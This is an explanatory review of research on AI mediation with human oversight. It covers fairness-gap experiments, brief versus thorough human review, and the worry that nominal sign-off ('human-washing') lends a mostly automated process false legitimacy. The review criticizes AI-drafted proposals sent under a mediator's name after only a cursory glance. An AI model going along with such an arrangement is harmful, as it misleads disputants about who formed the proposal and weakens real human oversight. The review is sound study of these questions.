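# Human Oversight of AI Mediation: Does It Win Disputants' Acceptance, and Does It Mislead Them?

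## Mediation, arbitration and the part a human can play beside an AI

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement that each of them is free to refuse. People use mediation for divorces, quarrels at work, business disputes and small claims. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals from these fields for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. Much of the job is reading and writing, and one of the 21 said that drafting the agreement in a complex case can take seven hours. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take over much of this work and can also suggest terms. An institution that uses such a model may keep a human mediator in charge of the whole process, or it may have a human only check the model's draft or only sign it.

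### Who can refuse the result

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties", so either party can refuse to settle. Arbitration is a private process in which a third party, chosen under the parties' agreement, gives a binding decision called an award. Someone can decline to sign an arbitration agreement, but after signing cannot reject the award because the amount is disappointing. A court's judgment binds even a defendant who never agreed to take part in the lawsuit. The losing party may be able to challenge an award or appeal a judgment, but another authority decides whether to overturn it.

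In practice, the distinction between mediation and arbitration is slightly less clear. Many countries require disputants to try mediation before they litigate, though agreement stays voluntary. A mediated settlement can also become binding once the parties have signed it or a court has approved it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, describes a New Jersey programme of the 1980s that sent car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to compulsory "non-binding arbitration". A litigant who disliked the result could reject it and go to trial. This freedom to refuse the outcome is the feature of mediation that matters most here, so evidence from such programmes bears on mediation more directly than evidence about ordinary arbitration awards does.

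### Accepting a result and thinking it legitimate

Acceptance is what disputants do or say they would do: enter the process, agree to the terms, or comply with the result. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, justified or not, that a process or authority is entitled to produce the result. Disputants can easily have one without the other. A tenant may obey an eviction order that she thinks the court had no right to make, because otherwise the bailiffs will come. A businessman may fully respect the mediator and still reject the terms.

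MacCoun reports a survey in which Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo asked Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. Trust in the authority predicted acceptance of the outcome with a coefficient of 0.46 (0 would mean no link), and the coefficient for fair treatment was 0.32. For a direct measure of compliance, these fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo's explanation was that fear of force can also produce compliance, so trust explains less of it. MacCoun also criticizes some studies for calling an attitude "compliance". Answers to a survey question such as "would you accept this decision?" are therefore weaker evidence about conduct than they seem.

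Whether a process *deserves* to be accepted is a question of normative legitimacy. Answering it takes an argument about what people are owed in a fair process, because neither acceptance nor perceived legitimacy can settle it. *Procedural justice* (2004), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, argues that a legitimate procedure in civil cases must aim at accuracy and give those it binds a reasonable chance to take part. By that standard, a process run by a charming but careless judge may be illegitimate even if everybody likes it. When Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, writes of the public's "willingness to legitimize" decisions, he means perceived legitimacy. His three experiments measure perceptions, as does most of the empirical literature.

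That literature connects these ideas through procedural justice, which is how fair people judge a process to be, apart from whether they won or lost. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded its study in the 1970s. They asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of resolving them, described without labels such as "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest procedure was the one in which each side's advocate argued the case before a neutral decision-maker. Thibaut and Walker explained this preference by control. Disputants can have control over the decision, or over the process, meaning the evidence and arguments that the third party hears. In mediation they keep control over the decision but give up some control over the process, whereas in court they give up the decision but keep their chance to make a case. On this account,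 people value having a say because it improves their chances of a good outcome.

The psychologists Lind and Tyler offer a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argue that people look to a procedure for signs of where they stand with the group and its authorities, so they care about neutrality, a trustworthy third party and respect. MacCoun concludes that the basic finding has held up remarkably well, but that the explanation by control has fared less well. The finding also extends to behaviour. In non-binding arbitration in American federal courts, litigants' decisions to accept the award correlated more strongly with their judgments of procedural fairness (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). These correlations don't establish cause, and the arbitrators were human, but they give a reason to expect that who handles a dispute, and how,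 could affect whether people accept the same sum of money. MacCoun sees a danger in this, because anyone who can supply the signs of a fair process can manipulate people who respond to them.

### Six ways to divide the work

Engineers have long used scales to describe how people and machines share a task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents a newer scale with five levels, each named after the human user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

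The same label can mean different things in different scales. In that scale the consultant is the human, whom a largely self-directed AI asks for advice. In another, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the consultant is the AI, and it acts only when a human calls on it. A deeper problem for disputes is that these scales have two actors, a user and a machine, whereas a mediation has at least two more parties, neither of whom operates the system. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy recount in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, writing on online dispute resolution, called technology the "fourth party", which may either support the human third party or replace that person. For the disputants it matters who talks to them as well as who does the thinking, so the table shows these separately, from the least automated arrangement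 to the most.

| Arrangement | Who speaks to the parties | Who forms the proposal | Who can change it before the parties receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The human | The human | The human |
| Human consults an AI | The human | The human, with the AI's advice to hand | The human |
| Human and AI co-lead | Both | Both, together or side by side | Both |
| AI drafts, human reviews | Usually the human | The AI | The human, who studies the case and may rewrite the draft |
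| AI drafts, human signs | The human in name, through the AI's text | The AI | The human on paper, by withholding the signature |
| AI alone | The AI | The AI | Nobody |

Real systems do not always fit in one row. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents an AI system that talks to the parties to prepare them before they meet, then gives a report to the human mediator, who still runs the session. An AI can also have influence outside the proposal. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) uses a Canadian government guide's list of thirteen things a mediator may do, including calming tempers, narrowing the issues and helping the parties judge their alternatives to settling. Proposing a solution is only the last of the thirteen, so an AI could frame the whole conversation even if a human wrote every figure in the proposal.

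The line between reviewing and signing is the hardest to draw, because the two arrangements can have identical rules. In both, a human receives the AI's text and has the power to stop it. They differ in whether that person works through the case, which an organisation chart will not show. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" among the design problems of the approver's role. The same question arises with the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review, but there the parties cannot refuse the result.

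### One dispute, seen by the homeowner

Suppose a builder claims 8,000 euros from a homeowner for work the homeowner calls defective. An AI system reads both sides' papers and proposes a settlement of 5,000 euros. Before seeing that proposal, the mediator had read the same papers and judged 3,500 euros to be reasonable. There is no official right answer, and either the AI or the mediator may have spotted something the other missed. Both the builder and the homeowner are free to refuse any figure.

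With a human alone, the homeowner tells her side in person, and at some point the mediator suggests 3,500 and explains why. The mediator might also suggest no figure. The mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed generally avoided prescribing solutions, though those who handled business and small claims were more directive, and a suggested sum would not be surprising in a dispute over a builder's bill.

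If the mediator consults an AI in private, the meeting looks the same to the disputant, but the figure the mediator proposes may change. After seeing the AI suggest 5,000, the mediator may keep to 3,500, move part of the way, or adopt the AI's figure. The disputant won't know which unless the mediator tells her. Of the 21 practitioners, 16 were interested in something similar, an AI co-mediator that could support a session without taking it over.

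Co-leading makes the AI visible to the disputants. The homeowner might see 5,000 on a screen, with the AI's reasons, and then hear the mediator say that 3,500 seems more reasonable. Of the six arrangements, this is the most likely to show her that the mediator and the AI disagree, and she can ask both of them why. But showing the AI's number can also hinder the negotiation. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a case in which an AI suggested a settlement number that anchored the negotiation and stalled it. This is a single recollection, but the builder could plausibly refuse to go below 5,000 once that number is on the screen.

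When the AI drafts, the homeowner typically gets a letter. It sets out the dispute, weighs the two sides and recommends a sum, and the mediator's name is at the bottom. A mediator who reviews the draft in earnest may cross out 5,000 and write 3,500, or may check the AI's reasoning, find it sound and leave the number alone. A mediator who merely signs sends out 5,000 as well. In these last two cases the homeowner holds the same letter, word for word. Behind one copy is an hour's work and a change of mind; behind the other, a few seconds and an estimate of 3,500 that nobody will ever mention to her. (An AI that only writes up terms on which the parties have already settled is a different matter, since the figure is then their own.)

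With an AI alone, the 5,000 arrives in a chat window or an email without a mediator's name, and the recipient may not realize that an AI sent it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people played online sellers in a dispute over a basketball jersey, against a buyer who was in fact an AI. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one, and some had none. The AI mediator used one model to rate, after each message, how badly the conversation needed help on a scale of one to ten, and a second model to write to the parties whenever the rating was above seven. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did. However, the human mediators were novices from a crowd-work site, so the result is weak evidence about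 professionals, and the disputants were playing a part for a small bonus. More relevant to the homeowner's situation, the sellers learned which of their counterparts had been AI only in a debriefing at the end.

The homeowner, then, can't reliably tell from what she sees which arrangement she is in. She might accept a mediator's proposal that she pay 5,000 euros when she would have rejected the same proposal from a machine. Research on the fairness gap, the difference between how fair people rate a human process and a fully automated one, gives some reason to expect this, although Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy stress that people's preferences between humans and AI in legal matters depend heavily on context. The first question is therefore whether the human's part in the process raises acceptance. The second is whether that acceptance is well informed, meaning that when the homeowner agrees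 to pay because the proposal carries the mediator's name, she has a true idea of what the mediator did to arrive at it.

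## Whether a human reviewer makes an automated decision seem fair

Most of the evidence on the fairness gap comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write a short story about a case, make several versions that differ in a detail or two, and give each participant one version at random. If participants who read that an algorithm decided the case think the decision less fair than those who read that a judge did, the cause is either that detail or chance, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation with enough participants. An obvious weakness of the method is that participants have nothing at stake. The stories also tend to be about courts, public authorities and arbitration, where the person concerned cannot refuse the result.

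### Human judges and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two large experiments of this kind in the United States. In the first, 1,710 people each read one story in which a man called John Smith lost. In the arbitration story, he had bought a $2,500 camera online, found what he believed was a smudge on the lens, and did not get a refund. In one of the court stories, he was denied bail on a drugs charge. In the other, he had robbed a bank, a teller had died of a heart attack, and he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human had made the decision and others that an algorithm had. The stories described both as highly competent, so readers had no obvious reason to think the algorithm was worse at the job. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7.

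On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points.

Of the three stories, the quarrel about the camera is closest to what a mediator handles. The human arbitrator averaged about 3.6 there and the algorithm about 3.2, a gap of 0.35. The gap was 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but chance could easily have produced these differences between settings, so the experiment doesn't show that people mind a machine less in arbitration than in a criminal court. More surprisingly, even the human arbitrator scored below 4, the neutral middle of the scale, while the human judge who imposed the maximum sentence scored almost 5. Readers may have felt that John deserved his refund and marked the procedure down because of the result. The choice of story moved the ratings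 by up to 1.4 points, about three times as much as the choice between human and machine.

Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing and whether people could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. For the algorithm, a hearing meant that John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised perceived fairness by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30, with no detectable difference between human and machine. Together these gains are about as large as the fairness gap between human and AI judges. An AI judge that holds a hearing and reaches an understandable decision may therefore seem roughly as fair as a human judge who does neither, an effect the researchers call "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge could also hold a hearing, and would then seem fairer again. Still, adding a human is only one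 of the ways to make an automated process seem fairer.

Similarly, in two vignette experiments with 1,822 participants, Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one to decide divorce cases. Mediators also handle many divorces, but unlike the judges in these vignettes, they cannot impose a result.

### Evidence that points the other way

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reviews findings like these alongside several that conflict with them. In one study, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In another, people rated algorithms and humans about equally across various decisions, but thought the algorithm fairer when the consequences were severe. Public employees thought an algorithm fairer for simple tasks and a human fairer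 for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. In an experiment on traffic policing, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were Black.

The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) also describes the evidence as inconsistent, but it notes that people tend to prefer a human for tasks that seem to need human skills, because they think algorithms lack intuition and judgment. Mediation seems to be such a task, though settling a disputed invoice with a clear paper trail might not be. As the traffic experiment showed, the preference also depends on which human the machine would replace.

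The clearest challenge comes from *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), an experiment with 362 people recruited through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid, and from solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The experimenters then put them in pairs, and a third party could redistribute the tokens within each pair. In some sessions, the participants chose whether this third party would be a human or an algorithm. If the two members of a pair disagreed, chance decided whose choice counted. The experimenters later converted the tokens to euros, and people took home €9.10 on average.

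The redistribution decisions had no officially correct answer. Someone might, for example, think it fair to share the winnings of a coin toss equally but to let people keep what they earned by effort. To build the algorithm, the researchers asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what they thought was fair. The program then picked each redistribution at random, with more popular answers more likely to be picked. The researchers told participants only that the algorithm would choose a fair distribution based on a survey.

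Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to prefer the human, except where they might fear bias. To test whether fear of bias mattered, the researchers had everyone choose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky, and in some sessions they told the human decision-maker which painting each person had picked. This gave the decision-maker a trivial but well-tested reason to favour one side. The share choosing the algorithm was almost the same in those sessions, at 64%, so fear of bias doesn't explain the preference.

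After the decisions were made, participants rated the human's and the algorithm's as equally fair but were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's. The algorithm chose its decisions at random, so its treatment of luck, effort and talent often followed no single principle, and participants reacted badly to redistributions that matched no idea of fairness. This may partly explain their lower satisfaction, and a better algorithm might not have had this problem.

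This resembles arbitration in form, since a third party imposed the division and the pair had to accept it. But the two people were not in a dispute and did not present a case to anyone, and the sums were small. The result is good evidence that people will sometimes enter a process run by a machine, and even prefer it. It is weaker evidence against the fairness gap in disputes, where a person may want someone to listen to a grievance. It also shows that what people choose beforehand can differ from how they feel about the outcome, and both matter to anyone offering an AI-led service.

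### How much of the gap a reviewer closes

Suppose that people rate an AI deciding alone at 3.0, a human deciding alone at 5.0, and an AI with a human reviewer at 4.5. The fairness gap is 2.0 points, and the reviewer has recovered 1.5 of them. The share of the gap closed is the hybrid rating minus the AI rating, divided by the human rating minus the AI rating:

(4.5 − 3.0) ÷ (5.0 − 3.0) = 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.75

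A share of 0 means the reviewer made no difference, and a share of 1 means people rated the hybrid the same as the human. A share above 1 means they preferred the hybrid to the human, and a share below 0 means adding the reviewer lowered their ratings.

The share makes studies with different scales comparable, but it has two drawbacks. When the gap is tiny, dividing by it produces absurd numbers. The share also doesn't measure whether the human process is any good. In the camera story, a reviewer who closed the entire gap would have raised the average rating from 3.2 to 3.6, which is still on the unfair side of neutral.

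Early research mostly found that people rated hybrid decisions as fairer than those made by an algorithm alone but less fair than those made by a human alone. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a 2020 study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, though people still rated purely human decisions higher. In the survey of public employees, the combination of human and algorithm also ranked in the middle, but the researcher could not rule out chance as the reason it scored below the human. On these results, the share of the gap closed would be between 0 and 1, with little indication of how much the human had to do to close it.

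### Judges who review briefly

The largest test of that question appeared in July 2026. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. The team included Hermstrüwer, Langenbach and all three researchers from the 2022 robot-court experiments. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the notice of a seminar on the paper, participants could get a robot court without human oversight, a human court without an algorithm, or a hybrid court in which a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. In both the human and hybrid courts, the researchers also varied how carefully the human worked, so some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one.

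People again rated the robot court as less fair than the human court. The hybrid court eliminated this gap, which is consistent with earlier research but a stronger effect. The new finding is that even a brief review eliminated the gap, with the share closed at about 1.

Chen and colleagues state this for the three kinds of case together. Two are criminal matters, in which the state acts against a defendant, and only the arbitration cases are between two private parties. The 2022 figures give no reason to think arbitration is an exception, but they suggest that the gap there may be small to begin with, in which case a reviewer has less of a gap to close.

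If the result carries over to other processes, an institution that cares only about fairness ratings has little reason to pay for a careful reviewer. In the dispute between the builder and the homeowner, the mediator would win about the same approval by spending two minutes on the AI's draft as by spending an hour. Chen and colleagues call this danger human-washing, the use of nominal human involvement to make an essentially automated process look legitimate. Their participants at least knew from the story that the review was brief, and they still rated the court as fair. A disputant who receives a signed letter usually doesn't know how thorough the review was.

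The hybrid court's effect varied by group. It closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Two seminar notices from before publication described the results differently. The University of Hong Kong reported that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. NJB, a Dutch law journal, reported that the fairness gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants.

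These statements can all be true, even though they sound contradictory, because "gap" sometimes means a difference between two courts and sometimes a difference between two groups of people. Suppose that Black participants rate the robot court at 4.0, the hybrid court at 4.2 and the human court at 4.4, while White participants rate them at 4.0, 5.0 and 5.0. Black participants then see a smaller difference between the human and robot courts, adding a human reviewer closes only half of that difference, and they rate the hybrid court lower than White participants do. People who expect less from human judges would have less reason to feel reassured by one, but the ratings alone are not enough to establish that this is the cause.

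If this group makes up a tenth of a mediation service's users, and the reviewer closes half of the gap for them and all of it for everyone else, the average share closed is still about 0.95. A satisfaction survey would look excellent, and the people least reassured by the reviewer would barely affect the results.

### Where more human work did raise the ratings

Three years earlier, two of the same researchers had found that the amount of human work did matter. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans from an online marketplace for paid tasks and described three decisions by public authorities: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each decision rested on a prediction, such as how likely a pupil was to graduate. Each participant read all three stories with the same division of labour between human and machine, and did not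 learn how any individual case turned out.

There were four divisions of labour. In one, a human analysed the material in depth and decided alone. In another, an algorithm analysed the material and decided, and no human could override it. The other two were hybrids in which the human had the final say. With high human involvement, the human always did a separate analysis and never relied on the computer's alone. With low involvement, the decision usually rested on the computer's analysis, and the human only sometimes studied the case. In mediation terms, low involvement is close to sign-off with an occasional real review.

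The table gives the average fairness ratings from 1 to 7, with the share of the gap closed worked out from them.

| Decision | Algorithm alone | Low human involvement | High human involvement | Human alone | Share closed, low | Share closed, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4.64 | 4.84 | 5.20 | 4.89 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| School admissions | 4.70 | 4.86 | 5.29 | 5.15 | 0.36 | 1.31 |
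| Refugee settlement | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.29 | 5.00 | 0.79 | 2.00 |
| Police patrols | 4.50 | 4.74 | 5.02 | 4.51 | No gap to close | No gap to close |

Participants rated high human involvement fairest, above even the human alone. They rated low involvement close to the human alone and a little above the algorithm. All the ratings were above 4, so participants found even full automation more fair than unfair.

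The share is not meaningful in the row for police patrols, because participants thought a police officer deciding alone about as fair as an algorithm. The gap between the two is only 0.01, so low involvement would "close" it 24 times over. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had made people trust human officers less. Yet high involvement still scored half a point more than either the officer or the algorithm alone, so participants evidently valued the combination for more than the presence of a human.

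School admissions give the least support to the idea that any human involvement is enough, because the gap was the widest of the three and low involvement closed only about a third of it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that the human decision-maker in this scenario was a board of several people rather than a single official, which may have made the human alternative more attractive. It is also the decision in which a family has a personal interest that it might want someone to consider, and in that respect it is perhaps the most like a dispute.

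The amount of human work mattered in the 2023 study but not in the 2026 one. The difference lies in thorough work, which raised fairness ratings a lot in the earlier study but not in the later one. In both studies, a hybrid with little human effort was rated close to the human alone when the researchers combined all the settings.

The most likely reason is that "low" and "high" involvement meant different things in the two studies. In the 2026 study, a judge with little involvement still reviewed the case briefly, while in the 2023 study, an official with little involvement usually did not study the case at all. Someone who reads about a brief review knows that a human looked at this file, but someone who reads that a human "sometimes" looks may assume that this file was not reviewed. Both results make sense if people care more about whether a human considered their case than about how long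 the human spent on it. None of these studies tested this directly by varying whether a human reviewed the case and the length of the review separately within one experiment.

The high-involvement version in the 2023 study also gave each case two full analyses, one by a human and one by a computer, which is more than any other version offered and more than a typical reviewer provides. Participants expected it to be more accurate, and that expectation accounted for a good part of its lead over the human alone. A judge who thoroughly reviews a recommendation may not seem to add a second opinion in the same way.

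The standard of comparison differed too. In 2023, the human deciding alone always made an in-depth analysis, whereas in 2026 some participants read about a human judge who made only a brief one. A hasty judge is easier to match, so averaging hasty and careful judges together would lower the standard for the hybrid. The setting may also matter, because people might assume that a judge who only glances at a file still brings training and a sense of duty to it, but not assume this of an immigration officer.

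Sample size is a poor explanation for the difference in results. The 2026 experiments had almost five times as many participants, so the researchers should have detected an effect of thoroughness as large as the one in 2023. The results by race are not fully consistent either. In 2023 Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than others across the four versions, while in 2026 they rated the hybrid courts lower than White participants did. The 2023 participants were people who do online tasks for money, and 63% were men, so their ratings are a poor guide to what any group in the wider population thinks.

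The low-involvement version in the 2023 study is probably the better model of a mediator who signs AI drafts in bulk and occasionally opens a file. The brief-review version in the 2026 study is closer to a mediator who reads every draft quickly. Based on these ratings, reading every draft quickly is the safer way to keep people's approval, though both studies concern authorities that can impose their decisions.

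### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Many claims that a reviewer closes the gap rest on a test that found no significant difference between ratings of the hybrid and the human. Such a test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value means that the data do not rule out chance, but it does not show that the two ratings are the same.

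The refugee story shows why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal". Low involvement did not differ significantly from the human alone (p = 0.582) or from the algorithm alone (p = 0.165). If that made it equal to both, the human and the algorithm would have to be equal to each other. Few people would conclude that from their ratings of 5.00 and 4.71, even though that difference was not quite significant either (p = 0.055).

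Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that 400 people in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 points, using a lenient standard of significance. The entire gap between human and algorithm in their study was 0.25 points. Their main tests were more sensitive because they used all three ratings from each person, but the margin of error was still wide compared with the differences they were measuring.

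A range of plausible values is more informative than a p-value. Across the three stories, low involvement scored 0.05 points below the human alone. With 400 people in each group and the standard deviation of 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed, a rough 95% range for the true difference runs from 0.27 below the human to 0.17 above. At the bottom of that range, the reviewer would not have made the decision seem any fairer than the algorithm's. This is unlikely, because low involvement scored significantly higher than the algorithm (p = 0.031). But the figures are consistent with a reviewer who closes half of the gap between the algorithm and the human.

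To show that two ratings are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.2 points, and check whether the whole range of plausible values for the difference lies within 0.2 points of zero. With ratings as spread out as these, the test needs about 1,000 people in each group for a margin of 0.2 points and about 4,000 for a margin of 0.1. If the 7,651 participants in the 2026 experiments were spread evenly over the five versions of the court, there were about 1,500 in each. A large remaining gap is therefore improbable, so the finding about brief review deserves to be taken seriously, but the experiments can't exclude a small gap, especially within a subgroup.

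The same reasoning applies to a much smaller study, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), in which 264 people rated the fairness of a legal decision that they were told came from a human, an AI or the two together. People thought the AI judge less fair in its procedure and in how it treated those involved, and they viewed the hybrid much as they viewed the human. This is useful support for the court experiments of 2026 because it comes from a separate group of researchers. But each of the three groups had only 88 people. If their ratings varied about as much as those in the 2023 study, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 points, which is more than the whole gap in the bail experiment of 2022. The AI judge's disadvantage was evidently big enough to detect, but a disadvantage half that size for the hybrid might not have been.

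A non-significant result also doesn't prove that occasional human review adds nothing. In two of the three stories that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used, police patrols (p = 0.199) and refugee settlement, low human involvement was not rated significantly fairer than the algorithm alone. But it was ahead by 0.24 and 0.23 points in those stories, and its slightly smaller lead of 0.20 across all three, which drew on more ratings, was significant.

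## Why a human's presence reassures people

In the 2026 court experiments of Chen and colleagues, a hasty human review reassured people no less than a thorough one, so people may want something other than careful work from the reviewer. Five explanations are plausible, each with its own prediction. They also differ in what reassurance remains once people learn that the human only signed.

| What people may believe about the human | What we should see if this explains the effect | Is the belief still true if the human only signed? |
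|---|---|---|
| The human makes the result more accurate | More human work reassures people more | No |
| The human can correct an error in an unusual case | A human who steps in only for doubtful cases is enough | No, unless the human will reopen the case on request |
| Someone can hold the human responsible | A named person who must answer for the result is enough, even one who does little | Yes, if somebody can really call the signer to account |
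| The human has listened | A conversation helps, and a reviewer who never meets the parties does not | Only if the human heard them earlier |
| The human holds the final authority | It matters who decides, and not how long they take | Yes, on paper |

The last column is an inference. None of the experiments below tested how participants react when they are told that a human really reviewed the outcome and then learn that the person only signed it.

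### A more accurate result

Expectations of accuracy partly explained why high human involvement did so well in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, looked more closely at what people think a human adds. They studied the case of a system that Amsterdam had planned for finding homes let illegally to tourists. This is a public authority enforcing its rules, which is very different from mediation.

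They began by interviewing 21 people for an hour each. The interviewees let their homes to holidaymakers, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, and could one day face such a system. They read a short news item about it and a description of how it worked. Most were optimistic about using an AI, and 13 mentioned its capacity to process data. But 19 of the 21 judged the competence of the process by how it divided the work between the AI and civil servants.

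Eight interviewees said a civil servant could correct the AI's errors, and one of them pointed out that databases can be out of date. Eight expected an official to see the "shades" of a case and fill in what the AI missed. Six wanted a chance to discuss and argue, five mentioned care, commitment or consideration, and three mentioned empathy and politeness. Only three were interested in what humans had done while building the system. These counts come from open conversation, so someone who didn't mention a feature may still value it.

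The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people recruited online, who did not need to have let a home. Each read one version of a story. In the automated version, an AI assessed a reported home and the owner got a warning letter based on that assessment. In the hybrid version, the AI flagged the home, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the warning. The researchers also varied whether the AI applied fixed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles), and then the fairness of the process.

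The hybrid scored higher on all three qualities, and people rated it about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The type of model and the source of the data had no detectable effect on perceived integrity on their own. Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method (unrelated to dispute mediation) that estimates how much of an effect occurs through a third factor. Perceived ability appeared to account for the civil servant's whole effect on perceived fairness, as the accuracy explanation predicts.

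However, perceived integrity also appeared to account for the whole effect. The estimates were 1.40 points through ability and 1.23 points through integrity, together more than twice the 1.25 points they were meant to explain. People who form a good impression of a decision-maker probably rate it highly on everything. Participants may also have rated the civil servant as able because they already thought the process was fair. The ability questions covered both flexibility and data processing, so they do not separate accuracy in ordinary cases from the handling of unusual ones.

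Older experiments show that concern about accuracy is unlikely to be the only reason people prefer a human decision-maker. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, had people in the United States and Canada read about life-and-death decisions. In one experiment, 214 participants read about an operation that could save a child from paralysis or kill him. Either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Participants still found it less acceptable for the computer to make the decision (2.71 on a five-point scale, against 3.43 for the doctor). One success could be luck, so participants may still have had some doubts about the computer's accuracy. In another experiment, greater expertise made a machine more acceptable, but only when the description made its advantage especially obvious.

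However much accuracy matters to people, a human's signature alone does not improve it. Someone who valued the human's involvement for the sake of accuracy may still trust the AI after learning that the human only signed, but that involvement no longer gives her a reason to.

### Someone who can correct an error

A human who corrects errors needs to work hard only on the cases that go wrong. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested almost exactly this arrangement in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants read that a bank had denied Kim a loan, for a house in some versions and a holiday in others. Some participants read that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee checked the decision whenever the system's confidence was low.

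The researchers also varied the explanation and Kim's options for contesting a rejection, each independently. Some participants saw an explanation of how each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the outcome. Some read that Kim could not contest a rejection, others that Kim could object and send new information for the same system to reassess, and others that Kim could ask a different human for a completely new decision.

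The bank employee made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was. That alone is weak evidence of no effect, so Yurrita and colleagues also compared the two possibilities directly. Their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which they call moderate evidence. If anything, the employee made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased. The explanation improved ratings of the information Kim received, while the chance to contest clearly raised ratings of the procedure, mainly because participants agreed that the decision could be corrected.

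People evidently care about correction, but this kind of human check didn't give it to them. A likely reason is that a system can be confident and wrong. If Kim's case were unusual in a way the bank's form didn't capture, the confidence score might be high and the employee would never see the file. An appeal lets the person who knows about the error start the correction. The two kinds of appeal raised the ratings about equally, although one of them returned the case to the same system.

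*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that people see human review as protection against system error, but that there is too little examination of what the oversight involves. A mediator who signs without opening the file cannot notice what the AI missed. Human review would then offer weaker protection, and only if the mediator were willing to look at the case properly once a party complained.

### Someone to hold responsible

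Neither of these experiments measured responsibility, so this explanation is supported mostly by its plausibility. It would explain why a very brief review succeeded, since a judge is answerable for a judgment however long it took. Perceived integrity in the rental experiment is the closest thing to evidence, because an official who must answer for a decision has a reason to follow the rules. But the participants might equally have thought that officials are more principled than software.

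Of the five beliefs, the belief that the human is responsible is the most likely to persist after people learn that the human only signed. People often sign things they have not read, and others still hold them to it. The reassurance is justified only if a party can complain when something goes wrong and the complaint has consequences for the signer. Responsibility without control also creates a problem for the signer, who may be blamed for a result they had little influence over.

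### Someone who has listened

One of the holiday landlords conceded that owners might lie to an official, but still wanted them to have a chance to "at least defend and argue". In the loan experiment, 47 of the 267 participants wrote that Kim should be able to discuss the decision with a human. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 when Kim could not contest the decision. The right to object with new information raised this to −0.81, and the right to have a human make a new decision raised it to −0.65. Both ratings are still negative, so filing an objection is apparently a poor substitute for a conversation.

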